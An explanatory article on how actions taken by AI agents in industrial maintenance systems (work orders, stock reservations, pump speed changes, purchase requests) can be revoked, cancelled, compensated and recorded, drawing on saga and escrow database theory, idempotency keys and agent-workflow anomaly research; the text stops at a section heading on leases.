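# Cancelling, Undoing and Recording the Actions of AI Agents in Industrial Operations

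## What agents do in industrial operations, and what cancelling an action involves

In industrial operations, an AI agent is a system built on a language model that chooses and carries out actions through software tools. It may open a repair order, change the order's priority or record that a mechanic used a spare part. Each request it sends to another system is a tool call. By 2026, the large business software vendors Oracle, IBM and ServiceNow offered agents for maintenance work. Some of an agent's actions will be based on mistakes, such as a faulty sensor reading, and someone will have to take them back. Deleting the record is seldom enough, because other people may already have acted on it. For example, a technician may have turned down another job, and a supplier may have packed a box.

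### The software an agent works in

Most plants of any size keep their maintenance records in a computerised maintenance management system (CMMS). Its central record is the work order, which authorises a job and lists its tasks, labour and parts. IBM's *7 steps for managing the work order process* says managers can use the CMMS to follow work orders through their life cycle in one place, at a desk or on a phone. Enterprise resource planning software, either separate or part of the same product, handles purchasing, stock, staff hours and costs. A year's maintenance across a portfolio of 32 sites may involve hundreds of thousands of work orders, according to *Deployed AI Agents for Industrial Asset Management* (Zhou, Patel and Bhattacharyya, 2026).

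Jobs share a stockroom record, which shows how many of each part are on the shelf and how many particular jobs have claimed. A claim is called a reservation, and it prevents other jobs from counting on that stock. Ending a reservation, which makes the stock available to other jobs again, is called a release. A reserved part stays on the shelf until someone picks it, and the store then records an issue. A clerk or a program can reverse a reservation by editing a record, but reversing an issue requires someone to carry the part back.

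Controllers sit below these systems. They are small industrial computers and motor drives that read sensors, act directly on pumps, valves and fans, and send readings to the systems above. At the IBM data centre that Zhou, Patel and Bhattacharyya studied, a separate program stores the sensor values and raises an alert when a value meets a preset condition. The alert may then lead to a work order. A command sent down to a controller changes the machine itself, often within seconds, and the CMMS may have no record of it.

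### What agents can already create or change

How much an agent can do without a person's approval varies, even among one vendor's products. Oracle's *AI Agent* page on the Maintenance Work Order Builder describes an agent that creates, updates and retrieves work orders from typed requests. The sample request is for a priority 1 emergency corrective order on a pump. The agent can also change an order's priority, its planned start date or the description of an operation. It cannot add or alter material or resource transactions, which record parts used and labour spent. Oracle describes no approval step between the request and the new order, so the request is in effect the authorisation.

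A different template, the Postmaintenance Work Recorder, does write to the stock record. Oracle's *AI Agent* page on the template describes it as a tool for technicians who have just finished an unplanned repair. The technician describes the job, and the agent creates the order, releases it (Oracle's term for clearing it for work), logs the parts and hours, and marks it complete, but does not close it. The technician must supply the item and quantity and check that the stockroom location is right. A mistake here leaves a wrong stock figure, which is a nuisance, but does not send anyone to repair equipment that is working properly.

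The Maintenance Operations Workspace comes closer to acting on an alarm. According to Oracle's *AI Agentic App* page, it turns predicted failures and abnormal readings into proposed corrective orders. If parts are short, it also proposes a purchase requisition, a transfer from another site or a substitute part. A supervisor applies the proposals, and Oracle advises checking them for accuracy first. The feature is off by default, and Oracle labels it an early release. Once the supervisor creates the corrective order, the proposal disappears from the list. Oracle does not explain whether the proposal returns if the supervisor then cancels the order, which would matter if the fault later turned out to be real.

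Manufacturing software goes a little further. Oracle's *AI Agent* page describes the Work Order Completion Assistant, which handles orders finished on the factory floor and awaiting review. The agent checks the orders for materials, labour, output and open exceptions, then completes those without discrepancies in bulk. A supervisor resolves the rest. Plants that have enabled electronic signatures for completion approval cannot use the agent. Oracle does not explain this restriction, but the most likely reason is that a signature has to belong to a person.

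Purchasing agents can act outside the company. Supply & Demand Chain Executive's *Oracle AI Agents to Drive Greater Efficiency Across Planning, Procurement, Manufacturing, Maintenance* describes an Autonomous Sourcing Agent for low-value, high-volume purchases, which picks eligible requisitions, invites suppliers to bid and sends the notifications. Material Handling & Logistics' *Supply Chain AI Agents* (2026) covered the same Oracle announcements on 1 April 2026. Company policy governs what the sourcing agent may do, so a person may decide only when writing the policy, not for each purchase. A cancel button in the buyer's software cannot recall an invitation that has already reached a supplier's inbox.

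ServiceNow's *Parts audit AI agent*, a page updated in August 2026, describes an agent that reads a technician's notes, matches them to parts and shows a summary. The agent then waits for a person to confirm before it records any part as used or removed.

IBM introduced an AI assistant in version 9.1 of Maximo, its maintenance suite. IBM's *Using the AI assistant* states that this assistant cannot automate tasks or create or edit data. For version 9.2, however, IBM's *Working smarter with agentic workflows in Maximo Assistant* announces that agents can change a work order's status, create follow-up orders and create service requests. They do so through a server that uses the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting language models to tools. Customers can also offer their own automation scripts to the agent as tools, so what it can do depends partly on what a plant's programmers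 have written. The announcement mentions no confirmation step for these changes. Since "cancelled" is normally one of a work order's possible statuses, an agent with permission to change status may also be able to cancel orders.

All of this comes from vendors' descriptions of what their products are built to do. The descriptions don't cover how often plants use these functions or how often the agents make mistakes.

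The most fully described system in daily use is IBM's CodeReAct, which runs at a data centre in Poughkeepsie, New York. The language model works in a loop, in which it writes down a thought about the task, writes and runs a piece of Python code, and reads the result. Its ready-made functions fall into five groups: standardising data, linking alerts to past work orders, finding patterns, forecasting, and recommending or bundling jobs. None of them operates equipment. The agent gathers alerts and unresolved orders and returns recommended work orders to the CMMS "for review and approval", as Zhou and colleagues put it, then archives its outputs and execution logs.

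The site's own engineers reported 25–40% faster diagnostics and fewer unplanned stoppages, but Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that stakeholders still wanted long-term validation and a comparison with simpler systems. The bench test is easier to judge. One version of the agent completed 72% of 36 typical maintenance requests at the first attempt, and another, built on a different model, completed 56%. Most failures were broken code or endless loops, and several rounds of feedback from a reviewing model fixed some of them. Both models are well behind the strongest of late 2026, so the percentages are a poor guide to what a current agent would manage. The finding that critical work orders still needed oversight during deployment is probably less dated.

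The same test set also covers false alarms. *An LLM-Agentic Framework for Intelligent Work Order Management in Industrial Maintenance* (Zhou and Patel, 2026) includes a request for the agent to find the meaningful 20% of alerts, given that 80% are likely spurious. The 80% is an assumption in the request, not a measured rate. Engineers who write such an assumption into a test presumably find it believable, and if they are right, an agent that opens work orders in response to alerts would open many unnecessary ones.

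### A pump repair ordered on a false alarm

In an invented example, a store has 4 bearings on hand, 1 of them reserved for another job. An agent reads a vibration alarm on a pump and opens a work order. It reserves 2 bearings, which leaves 1 free, books a technician for 4 hours, and submits a purchase request for a seal. It also lowers the pump's speed from 100% to 80% to protect it until the repair. After 40 minutes, an engineer traces the alarm to a loose sensor, and the planner cancels the work order.

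No single product described above does all of this. Oracle's workspace would propose the order and the purchase but leave both to a supervisor, and its Work Order Builder could not record any use of the bearings. None of the documented agents commands a controller, so the speed change goes furthest beyond what they do. A plant could still assemble such an agent from several tools and its own scripts. The example includes the speed change because it has a physical effect that editing a maintenance record cannot undo.

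### Revoking, cancelling and compensating

"Undo it" could mean three things to the people in that plant. The manager might want revocation, which withdraws the agent's authority to take any further action. Revocation by itself doesn't reverse anything that has already happened, so the order stays open, the bearings stay reserved and the pump keeps turning at 80%.

The planner is cancelling the work order, which means withdrawing one instruction that the agent has already issued. The work order's status changes to "cancelled". Any other changes depend on how the records are linked. The reservation and the technician's booking usually refer to the work order, so the software can end them along with it, although products differ. The request for the seal may already be in a buyer's queue. The pump's controller has no record of the work order, and the pump's speed will not change until someone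 sends a new command.

That command is an example of compensation, a new action that offsets the effect of a completed one. Returning an issued part to stock is another. Database researchers use the term "saga" for a chain of separately completed steps, each paired with its compensation. Residue is any effect that remains uncompensated after the work that caused it has been cancelled. Examples would be two bearings still reserved for a cancelled order, or a pump left at 80% over the weekend.

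Doing one of these without the others can cause problems. If the planner cancels the order but nobody revokes the agent's authority or fixes the sensor, the alarm sounds again and the agent may open the same order a second time. Having the agent check for existing orders might not prevent this, because a cancelled order no longer counts as open. The agent may also fail to check properly. One of the CodeReAct test requests asks for a recommendation only if no corrective order exists yet, and one of the two models failed to make that check properly. If the manager instead revokes the agent's authority at once, the agent cannot repeat the order. But if the plant was relying on the agent to release the bearings and reset the speed, people now have to do it, and they need to know what to put right.

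Effects differ in how fully they can be put right. An effect is restorable if the earlier state can be brought back exactly. It is compensable if a new action can offset it, usually at a cost. It is irreversible if nobody can undo it, though money or extra work may reduce the loss.

| Effect at 40 minutes | What someone can do | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| 2 bearings reserved, still on the shelf | Release them, so that 3 are free again | Restorable |
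| Pump speed set to 80% | Set it back to 100% | Restorable |
| Technician booked, not yet started | Free the 4 hours | Restorable |
| Technician already at the pump | Pay for the time spent and reassign the rest | Compensable |
| Seal requested, no order placed | Withdraw the request | Restorable |
| Seal ordered, not yet shipped | Cancel with the supplier, perhaps for a fee | Compensable |
| Seal shipped | Keep it or send it back at the plant's expense | Irreversible |
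| Output lost at the lower speed | Run longer later, if there is spare capacity | Irreversible |

The seal appears three times because its class depends on when the purchase is cancelled. In the first minutes, the order is still in a queue, and a planner can withdraw it without anyone outside noticing. Once the supplier has shipped the seal, the plant can return it but cannot undo the packing and shipping, and it must pay for freight either way. An agent that buys quickly therefore shortens the period in which the plant can cancel cheaply.

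If flow is proportional to speed, as it roughly is for a centrifugal pump with little height to lift against, running at 80% speed for 40 minutes loses as much output as stopping for 8 minutes. A full tank downstream might cover the shortfall, but a plant without a buffer loses that output even if its records are later put in order.

Even the actions in the restorable rows can be fully undone only if nobody else has acted in between. During the 40 minutes, an operator may have set the pump to 90% for her own reasons, and returning it to 100% without checking would overwrite her decision. Another planner who needed 2 bearings and saw only 1 free may have postponed a job or ordered more. Releasing the reservation corrects the stock record but doesn't reschedule the postponed job.

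### Keeping a record of what happened

Anyone who corrects the effects of the agent's actions, or reviews the case later, has to reconstruct what happened and in what order. An audit trail is a time-ordered record of who or what did which action, on what authority and with what result. For the pump, it would show the alarm, each of the agent's tool calls, the planner's cancellation and every later correction, including the speed command, which may be recorded in a different system's log. CodeReAct's archived logs partly serve this purpose. Zhou and colleagues found that engineers valued auditable logs and interpretable outputs as much as accuracy.

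A reason code is an entry from a fixed list that states why someone took, changed or cancelled an action. For example, a planner cancelling an order might choose "sensor fault" rather than "duplicate order" or "part unavailable". Because the list is fixed, a reviewer can count how many of last year's cancellations were recorded as sensor faults, which is hard to do with free text.

Coded lists already exist for the maintenance work itself. Zhou and Patel used a language model and ISO 14224, an international standard for reliability and maintenance data, to draw up 137 failure and maintenance codes for chillers, then had past work orders labelled from their written descriptions. Their published examples name kinds of work, such as a compressor overhaul or a vibration analysis. Such a code would identify the pump job as a bearing repair without showing that the bearing was sound. If the agent's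 description of the fault was wrong, a code inferred from it would repeat the error.

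## Theory of cancellation: why completed steps are compensated and not erased

When the planner cancels the pump order, no single command can return the plant to its state 40 minutes earlier. A single database can undo its own unfinished work, and people used to an undo button tend to expect the same from a chain of systems. Database researchers explained in the 1980s why a chain is different, and most current proposals for cancelling agents' actions build on that explanation.

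### Why rollback works only inside one database

A transaction is a group of reads and writes that a database treats as one unit. *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions* (Korth, Levy and Silberschatz, 1990) describes the usual way to undo one. The database logs each item's value before the transaction changes it, and writes the old values back if the transaction aborts. If the maintenance system crashes halfway through reserving 2 of 3 free bearings, it restarts with all 3 free.

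Restoring the old values works only while no other transaction has used the new ones. If another transaction has read them, the database must abort that one too, then any that read its results, and so on. Most databases avoid this cascade by hiding a transaction's changes until it commits, which makes them final. Other users who need the same records have to wait, normally for a fraction of a second. Standard recovery cannot undo a transaction after it commits.

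The agent's pump job runs through a maintenance system, a purchasing system and a motor controller. Each finishes its own part within seconds, and none of them logs the old values held by the others. To hide the changes until the repair was certain, each system would have to keep its records locked, and no other planner could reserve a bearing for 40 minutes. Protocols exist for committing in several systems at once, but Stonebraker, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency and Correctness in Data-Oriented Workflow Systems*, do not expect outside services to support them soon, because each service would have to hold locks while waiting to learn whether the others can commit. No protocol could hide a change in the pump's speed, because the water is already moving more slowly.

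### The saga

In *SAGAS*, Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987) proposed splitting a long transaction into a sequence of short ones so that long jobs would stop holding locks. Each short transaction commits separately, and other users' work can run in between. The system guarantees that either all the steps complete or compensating transactions run "to amend a partial execution". "Amend" is accurate because other people can see and use a step's result before the compensation runs. Some later summaries overstate the guarantee, such as DevPath's course page *Long-Lived Transactions and Sagas*, which states that either all of the transactions succeed or none do.

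Formally, the steps are T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ, and each step Tᵢ has a compensation Cᵢ. If nothing fails, the system runs T₁ to Tₙ and no compensation. If step k fails, the database rolls back Tₖ in the ordinary way, because Tₖ has not committed. The system then compensates the earlier steps, starting with the latest:

T₁, T₂, …, Tₖ₋₁, Cₖ₋₁, …, C₂, C₁

Compensations run in reverse order because later steps often depend on earlier ones. For instance, a reservation refers to a work order, so it is safer to release the reservation while the work order still exists. *Static vs Dynamic SAGAs* (2010), which treats sagas as a formal calculus, also has a rule that the compensations for parallel steps run in parallel.

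For the pump, T₁ opens the work order, T₂ reserves 2 bearings, T₃ books the technician, T₄ requests the seal and T₅ lowers the speed to 80%. If the purchasing system rejects the seal request, k = 4 and the full sequence is T₁, T₂, T₃, C₃, C₂, C₁. The agent frees the technician, releases the bearings and cancels the work order, and it never changes the pump's speed.

The cancellation in the example is harder to fit into the saga model because no step failed. All five succeeded within a minute or so, and the saga finished long before the alarm turned out to be false. A designer could add a sixth step, "confirm the fault", which keeps the saga open until someone has looked at the pump. The engineer's discovery of the loose sensor then counts as a failure at k = 6. C₅ sets the pump back to 100%, C₄ withdraws the seal request, C₃ frees the technician, C₂ releases the bearings and C₁ marks the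 order cancelled. A planner who only clicks "cancel" on the work order starts with C₁, and the other four compensations may not follow.

Compensations can fail too. *Static vs Dynamic SAGAs* treats a compensation that aborts as a catastrophe that ends the whole process. Korth and colleagues require a compensation, once begun, to run to the end, even if the system crashes and has to resume it after restarting. Stonebraker and colleagues require the same of modern workflow software, arguing that few developers write sagas that survive a server crash. But C₄ could also fail because a buyer has already ordered the seal. Restarting the software doesn't help with that, so a person has to decide whether to pay the cancellation fee or keep the part.

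Stonebraker and colleagues advise putting any step that can't be undone at the end of a workflow, and splitting the workflow if it has two such steps. In the pump example, the agent would buy the seal only after the engineer had confirmed the fault. The plant would then pay no freight for a false alarm, but the seal would be delayed by 40 minutes if the fault was real, which seems a good trade unless the pump is critical. They also estimate, from experience, that error handling makes up 90% of such an application's code. Two of the four work at DBOS, a company that sells software for this problem, so the figure is best taken as a rough impression.

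In their own test, on a simulated online shop, one long transaction performed better when few users competed for the same records, but sagas got more work done when many users competed or when steps took a long time. This suggests using a saga for a repair that stays open for 40 minutes and draws on a storeroom that every planner uses.

### What a compensation must achieve once others have acted

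Garcia-Molina and Salem's scheme specifies when compensations run. Three years later, Korth and colleagues addressed what each compensation should accomplish. They were motivated partly by transactions committed "erroneously", which the system had no reason to refuse and which people found reason to regret only afterwards. An action based on readings from a loose vibration sensor is one example.

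Cancelling a step by writing back the old value goes wrong if anyone else has changed the record since. For example, a store has 3 free bearings and an agent reserves 2, leaving 1. Another planner then reserves the last one, leaving 0. If the cancellation resets the count to 3, it also removes the planner's reservation from the count. The right compensation adds 2 to the current count, which gives 2. Stonebraker and colleagues use a similar case to explain why workflow software can't simply restore old stock figures.

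Korth and colleagues call a transaction "dependent" if it read something that the cancelled transaction had written. Their aim is to leave the dependents' effects in place and still bring the database to a consistent state. That state need not match the one the database would have reached if the cancelled transaction had never run. They set three conditions:

- If nobody else has used an item in the meantime, compensation amounts to a plain undo of that item.
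- Other transactions see the database either before the compensation or after it, and never halfway through.
- If a condition held before the cancelled transaction began, and the dependents' work also ensures it, the compensation must not break it. "Reservations never exceed the stock on the shelf" would be such a condition.

They also define a stricter standard called soundness. Let S be the starting state, X the full history (the cancelled transaction, its dependents and the compensation), and Y a history of the dependents alone. X is sound if some Y exists for which X(S) = Y(S), meaning that the compensation leaves the database in a state it could have reached if the cancelled transaction had never happened.

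Their airline example does not meet this standard. A flight has 100 seats, of which 95 are reserved, and the airline has turned away 10 requests. One customer reserves the last 5 seats. Another asks for 3 and is turned away because the flight is full. The first customer then cancels. The flight ends with 95 reserved seats and 11 rejections. Without the first customer, it would have had 98 reserved seats and 10 rejections. Korth and colleagues consider this outcome unsound but "intuitively acceptable", though it may not be acceptable to the customer who was refused the 3 seats.

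The pump's cancellation can fail in the same way for the planner who postponed her 2-bearing job. Releasing the agent's reservation brings the number of free bearings back to 3, but without the false alarm her job would have gone ahead on time and left 1 free.

Soundness depends largely on whether operations commute, meaning that their order doesn't affect the result. Adding 2 to a stock count and subtracting 1 from it commute, but setting a pump to 100% and setting it to 90% do not, because the last command determines the setting. Korth and colleagues prove that if every operation of the dependents commutes with every operation of the compensation, the history is sound. They illustrate the theorem with a dependent transaction that has no if-then branches, and they point out that this matters. The postponed job came from such a branch (reserve if at least 2 are free, otherwise wait). Stock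 counts are therefore fairly easy to compensate, but it is harder to compensate the decisions people base on them.

Compensation can fail even in a workflow made only of increments and decrements, on counts that may not go below zero. If an agent adds 2 bearings to the stock by mistake and someone then uses them, taking 2 off again would push the count below zero. Stonebraker and colleagues go further than the theory allows when they argue that such a workflow can always be backed out. Their argument does hold for a release, which only adds to the free count.

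Much of compensation is a matter of policy. Korth and colleagues observe that when a customer returns goods, the shop must decide whether to give a refund or store credit, and whether to cancel the replacement stock it has ordered. A cancelled airline seat may go to someone on the waiting list. A plant could likewise offer the released bearings to the postponed job, but somebody has to write that rule, and the software needs a log that shows which job was waiting. Korth and colleagues' theory leaves out actions that no later step can reverse, such as dispensing money or firing a missile.

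### Lost acknowledgements and idempotency keys

All of this assumes that the caller can determine which steps took place, but over a network it may not be able to. For example, the agent sends the seal request, the purchasing system records it, and the confirmation gets lost on the way back. The agent cannot distinguish this lost acknowledgement from a request that never arrived.

*The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field* (Jena, Dalal and Tishkin, 2026), a draft internet standard, starts from this situation. An operation is idempotent if doing it several times has the same effect as doing it once. "Set the pump to 80%" is idempotent, so the agent can normally repeat it without harm, provided nobody has changed the speed in between. "Lower the speed by 20 points" is not, because repeating it takes a pump that was running at 100% down to 60% instead of 80%. Creating a purchase request for a seal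 isn't idempotent either, since a second attempt may result in a second seal.

The remedy they describe is a key, usually a long random identifier, that the caller generates and attaches to the request. If the same key arrives again after the first request has finished, the server should report that the job is done without repeating it. If the first request is still running, the server should return a conflict error. It should also reject a request that reuses a key with different contents.

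That last rule could cause a language model's retry to fail. A model asked to try again may reword the request, for example changing "replace drive-end bearing" to "bearing replacement, drive end", and a server that compares the full text would refuse it. If the model also generated a new key, the server could not detect the repeat, and the plant would get a duplicate order. The program around the model therefore needs to save both the key and the exact request before the first attempt, and resend them unchanged.

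A key has no effect unless the server honours it, and Jena and colleagues warn that a caller can't assume it will without prior knowledge. Servers may also delete old keys, so a retry after the weekend could be treated as a new request. The draft lists many organisations that already use such keys or something similar, most of them in payments, such as Stripe, Adyen and PayPal. None is a maintenance software vendor, though the draft doesn't present the list as complete.

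If a request has no key, Stonebraker and colleagues suggest defensive programming, in which the caller reads the current value, sends the request, and reads the value again if no reply comes. Suppose 3 bearings are free and the request is to reserve 2. If the second reading is 3, the caller should resend; if it is 1, the reservation worked; and if it is 2, the caller can't tell. Even a reading of 1 is reliable only if the caller has locked the record, since otherwise another planner might have taken the 2 bearings. They conclude, "Obviously, this is a mess", and add that most platforms simply assume idempotency.

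### Eight ways an agent's work can end up inconsistent

*When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) applies these older ideas to agents. In its opening example, an agent with a budget of 1,500 euros books a 900-euro flight and a 700-euro hotel at the same time. Both bookings succeed, but together they exceed the budget. The agent cancels the hotel, but the flight is non-refundable, so the traveller has paid for a trip that isn't happening even though every tool worked correctly.

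The effect-history model keeps two separate records. One lists which effects occurred in the world and which of them a later action neutralised. The other lists what the runtime, the program that runs the agent and sends its tool calls, has observed about each attempt: "confirmed", "failed" or "unknown". A lost acknowledgement is then an effect that occurred in the world but is "unknown" to the runtime. An execution is safe if the surviving effects fit the workflow's outcome, whether it committed or aborted.

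Eight patterns break this rule, and Trofimov and Novikov sort them into three families by cause. Duplicated, missing and orphaned effects come from uncertainty, because the runtime must act without confirmation of whether a call worked. Residue, premature effects and contaminated effects come from the structure of the workflow. Conflicting and phantom effects arise when the workflow interacts with someone else's.

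| Anomaly | In the pump example | What the tools would have to offer |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicated effect | The reply to the seal request is lost, the agent asks again, and the plant buys 2 seals | A way to recognise the repeat |
| Missing effect | The agent assumes that the technician's booking went through, and nobody turns up | A final answer on whether the booking exists |
| Orphaned compensation | The agent releases 2 bearings without knowing whether it ever reserved them | A final answer first, or a release that checks for itself |
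| Residue | The planner cancels the order and the pump stays at 80% | A compensation that works, or a way to delay the effect |
| Premature effect | The seal order reaches the supplier before anyone has checked the fault | A quote, a trial run or a hold |
| Contaminated effect | A second agent confirms a job next door because the technician will be on site, and then his booking falls through | A record of which effects depend on which |
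| Conflicting effects | The agent sets the pump to 80% while an energy-saving program sets it to 90% | Something that puts the commands in order |
| Phantom compensation | The agent releases the bearings, but the other planner's job stays postponed | Control over who sees a provisional change |

Orphaned compensation can corrupt a record. If the reservation never happened and the agent adds 2 to the free count anyway, the system shows 5 free bearings when only 3 are free. A release avoids this problem if it is tied to a particular reservation and does nothing when that reservation doesn't exist.

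Contaminated effects and phantom compensation both involve someone relying on a step that later disappears, but they differ in whether software can block that reliance. The second agent's job went through software that could have held it until the technician's booking was firm, whereas the planner decided for herself after looking at a screen. Her postponed job is the same kind of case that kept Korth and colleagues' histories from being sound, except that it happened outside the database.

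Premature and conflicting effects are violations only if a plant's managers want that much protection. If they are willing to order early and pay for the occasional return, they have no reason to forbid early orders.

Trofimov and Novikov do not claim to have proved their list of eight anomalies complete. They also exclude planning errors, so the list does not cover the false alarm or the agent's decision to believe it. An agent could avoid all eight anomalies and still order an unnecessary repair. Trofimov and Novikov compared the stated coverage of six agent runtimes and research prototypes, including Atomix and RAC, and none covered the full list.

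### What a caller cannot guarantee

Some of these anomalies can occur however good the runtime is. Trofimov and Novikov set out four limits that apply when tools expose no information about their state. The limit on unknown outcomes matters most for cancellation. According to this limit, when the outcome of a tool call is unclear, no procedure can both end the workflow and guarantee that there are no duplicated, missing or orphaned effects and no residue.

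In the seal request example, the agent has sent the request and received no reply. The agent has the same evidence whether or not the purchasing system recorded the request, so any fixed rule leads to the same action in both cases.

| What the agent does | If the request was recorded | If it was not |
|---|---|---|
| Sends it again | 2 seals | 1 seal, as intended |
| Carries on as if it worked | 1 seal, as intended | No seal on the day of the repair |
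| Issues a compensation | Request withdrawn | Compensation for something that never happened |
| Abandons the job and leaves the request alone | An unwanted seal arrives | Nothing to clean up |

Every row of the table has one bad outcome. The agent can avoid choosing by waiting, but then the job never ends. Even if a retry gets a reply, the agent still has no evidence about the first attempt.

The compensation row is the least convincing. Withdrawing a request that doesn't exist would normally just produce an error message. Trofimov and Novikov count it as a violation even if the records end up correct, because the runtime acted on a guess. They don't count it if the tool checks for itself and withdraws only what it finds, but such a tool is no longer one that reveals nothing. The agent may also be unable to specify which request to withdraw, because the lost reply probably contained the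 request's number.

The premise is stronger than many plants will need to accept. If the purchasing system lets the agent search open requests, the agent can check whether its request arrived. Finding the request confirms that it did, but not finding it is weaker evidence, because the original message could still be in a queue and arrive a minute later. An idempotency key removes this uncertainty by letting the agent resend the request and get the original result. The limit also rules out only a guarantee, so for a cheap seal, an occasional duplicate may be acceptable in exchange for a simple rule. Trofimov and Novikov do not measure how often outcomes are unknown, and they leave formal proofs of all four limits to future work.

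The other three limits concern effects that nobody can take back:

- If two workflows produce irreversible effects that clash, no general method repairs the result. Something must put them in order beforehand.
- Once an outsider has seen an effect and reacted, withdrawing the effect does not withdraw the reaction. The only protection is to control what outsiders see and when.
- If a job needs irreversible effects in several tools, a caller cannot make them happen all together or not at all. A crash between ordering the seal and engaging an outside contractor leaves the plant with one and not the other, unless both systems can prepare first and commit on a signal.

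The middle one applies to the pump from the first minute. The other planner can see the lower bearing count at once and may act on it long before anyone questions the alarm.

### What tools declare about themselves

A caller could avoid much of this if tools published how they behave. Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the standard through which IBM's Maximo agents reach their tools, a server gives the agent a list of tools, each with a description and the inputs it accepts. Since March 2025, the server can also attach four yes-or-no hints to a tool, indicating whether it only reads data, whether it is destructive, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether it deals with the outside world. The hints are optional, and nothing enforces them.

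An agent cannot learn how to cancel an action from any of the four hints. The hint on repetition comes with no idempotency key, and no hint covers how to look up an action's outcome or reverse it. A revision in November 2025 added an experimental feature called tasks, which gives the caller a handle for checking on a long job. The handle helps when an outcome is unknown, unless the reply containing it is lost.

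Trofimov and Novikov took a snapshot of the official MCP registry on 27 July 2026 to find out what servers declare in practice. They queried all 9,234 servers that had a remote address. Of these, 4,838 returned at least one tool, giving a list of 98,291 tools. Most of the other servers failed to connect.

Of the tools, 74.0% have at least one hint and 61.7% have all four. These shares are high partly because one publisher, pipeworx-io, accounts for 44,227 of the tools (45.0%) and fills in all four hints on every one. Without that publisher, the shares fall to 52.8% and 30.3%.

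The destructive hint is the most relevant to cancellation, and 65.8% of tools include it. Most of those tools only read data, so the hint doesn't apply to them. It applies to 12.9% of all tools, about 12,700, and 3.1% of all tools are marked as destructive. Excluding the dominant publisher barely changes these figures, to 11.7% and 3.2%. So for roughly seven in eight tools, an agent can't use this hint to tell whether a call could destroy something, although for many of them it can tell from the read-only hint.

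Trofimov and Novikov did not call any of the tools, so the census covers declarations, not behaviour. A tool with no hints may still recognise repeated requests, and a reassuring label may be wrong. The registry is also public, whereas a plant would normally keep its maintenance system's server on a private network. To find out what happens when an agent repeats or cancels a reservation in that system, an engineer will have to try it on a test copy.

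## Theory of reservations: how shared stock is held and released

Stock counts are among the easier things to compensate, provided that the software keeps track of which job has claimed what. The basic arithmetic is one subtraction:

available = on hand − reserved

While the pump order is open, 3 of the 4 bearings on the shelf are reserved, 2 for the agent and 1 for the other job, so 4 − 3 = 1 is available. A correct release subtracts the agent's 2 from the reserved count and leaves the shelf count at 4, so 4 − 1 = 3 are available.

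### When a release goes wrong

If the release never arrives, the record still shows 1 bearing available after the cancellation, and no other job can use the 2 blocked bearings. The error can also lead to unnecessary purchases. Suppose the store's software checks stock every night and reorders any part with fewer than 2 available. The low figure probably does no harm during the 40 minutes before the cancellation, but if the release is still missing that night, the software orders more bearings even though the store has 3 to spare.

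The opposite error is to apply the release twice. The agent may resend the release because the first reply was lost, or it may send its own release after the maintenance system has already ended the reservation because the planner cancelled the order. If the software keeps only a running total, reserved falls from 3 to 1 and then to −1, and the record shows 4 − (−1) = 5 available when only 4 are on hand.

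A negative total is at least easy to spot. If the other job had reserved 2 bearings instead of 1, the same mistake would take the total from 4 to 2 and then to 0. Nothing would look wrong, but the other job would have lost its claim.

Releasing stock by reservation identifier prevents a repeated cancellation from releasing the same stock twice. The store keeps a record for each reservation, such as "R-17: 2 bearings, pump order", and adds up the open records to get the reserved quantity. Closing R-17 reduces that quantity by 2, and closing it again changes nothing. Oracle's *Try-Confirm/Cancel Transaction Protocol* describes a variant in which the software deducts the quantity from stock and writes a reservation record. A cancellation adds back the amount in that record and deletes the record. Both changes need to happen in one database transaction, or the software could add the amount back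 twice after a crash.

Cancellation takes more work once the technician has collected a part. If he has taken 1 of the 2 bearings, the planner has to release one and get the other returned:

| Step | On hand | Reserved | Available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order stands, nothing collected | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Technician collects 1 bearing | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Planner releases the uncollected bearing | 3 | 1 | 2 |
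| Technician returns the other bearing | 4 | 1 | 3 |

Software that released the original 2 would show 3 − 0 = 3 bearings available before the return and 4 after it. Both figures are one too high because the other job still needs its bearing.

### Escrow

*The Escrow Transactional Method* (O'Neil, 1986) proposed locking only a quantity, so that a long transaction need not lock a whole record. The name comes from banking, where an escrow account sets aside part of a balance for a particular purpose. A program requests a quantity from the database and states a condition, such as "at least 0 must remain". The database grants the request only if it can guarantee the quantity no matter what the other open transactions do.

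To give that guarantee, the database keeps three figures for each stock item. "Inf" is the lowest value the count could reach under any combination of commits and aborts, "sup" is the highest, and "val" is the value if every open transaction commits. Each granted request also gets a journal entry with the transaction's identifier, quantity and condition. If the transaction aborts, the database uses the entry to put the quantity back. O'Neil works through an example that starts with 100 items:

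| Event | Inf | Val | Sup |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sets aside 50 | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| B asks for 50, with at least 20 to remain: refused, as inf would be 0 | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| B sets aside 20, with at least 30 to remain | 30 | 30 | 100 |
| A asks for 20 more: refused, as inf would be 10 and break B's condition | 30 | 30 | 100 |
| C prepares to add 30 | 30 | 60 | 130 |
| A commits | 30 | 60 | 80 |
| B aborts | 50 | 80 | 80 |
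| C commits | 80 | 80 | 80 |

C's 30 items raise sup at once, but they don't raise inf until C commits, so nobody can claim stock that may never arrive.

When jobs only take stock out, inf equals the available figure. With both reservations open, the bearing record has an inf of 1 and a sup of 4. A planner who needs 2 gets an immediate refusal, but her software can check sup, which shows that 2 might become available. O'Neil suggests warning the clerk in such cases, and perhaps creating a back order and testing again later. With such a warning, the planner in the pump example might have waited an hour before postponing her job.

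O'Neil also wanted a clerk to be able to hold stock while a customer made up his mind. The program marks such a request as recoverable so that the hold survives a database crash. When the database restarts, it rolls back unmarked requests. However, a recoverable request has no expiry time, so if the agent crashes, the restarted agent or a person has to abort the transaction. O'Neil considered it tolerable for some stock to stay held in the meantime because normal work could continue with the rest. This argument is more convincing for a warehouse with thousands of items than for a store with 4 bearings.

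A restarted agent may also have lost track of what it reserved. In *From Conversations to Commitments*, a design study of agents that book hotel rooms for an airline's stranded passengers, Eberhardt and Habiba (2026) point out that replaying a conversation does not recover a lost ledger of resources. The agent would do better to query the store for reservations open in its name.

Oracle's database now includes escrow as a feature called "lock-free reservations". According to Oracle's blog, a programmer declares a numeric column "reservable", and the database creates a journal table for it. Oracle's *Developing Applications with Sagas* adds that the database automatically reverses changes to such a column when a saga rolls back. A developer would therefore still have to write the compensation for the technician's booking, but not for the bearing count.

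### Leases

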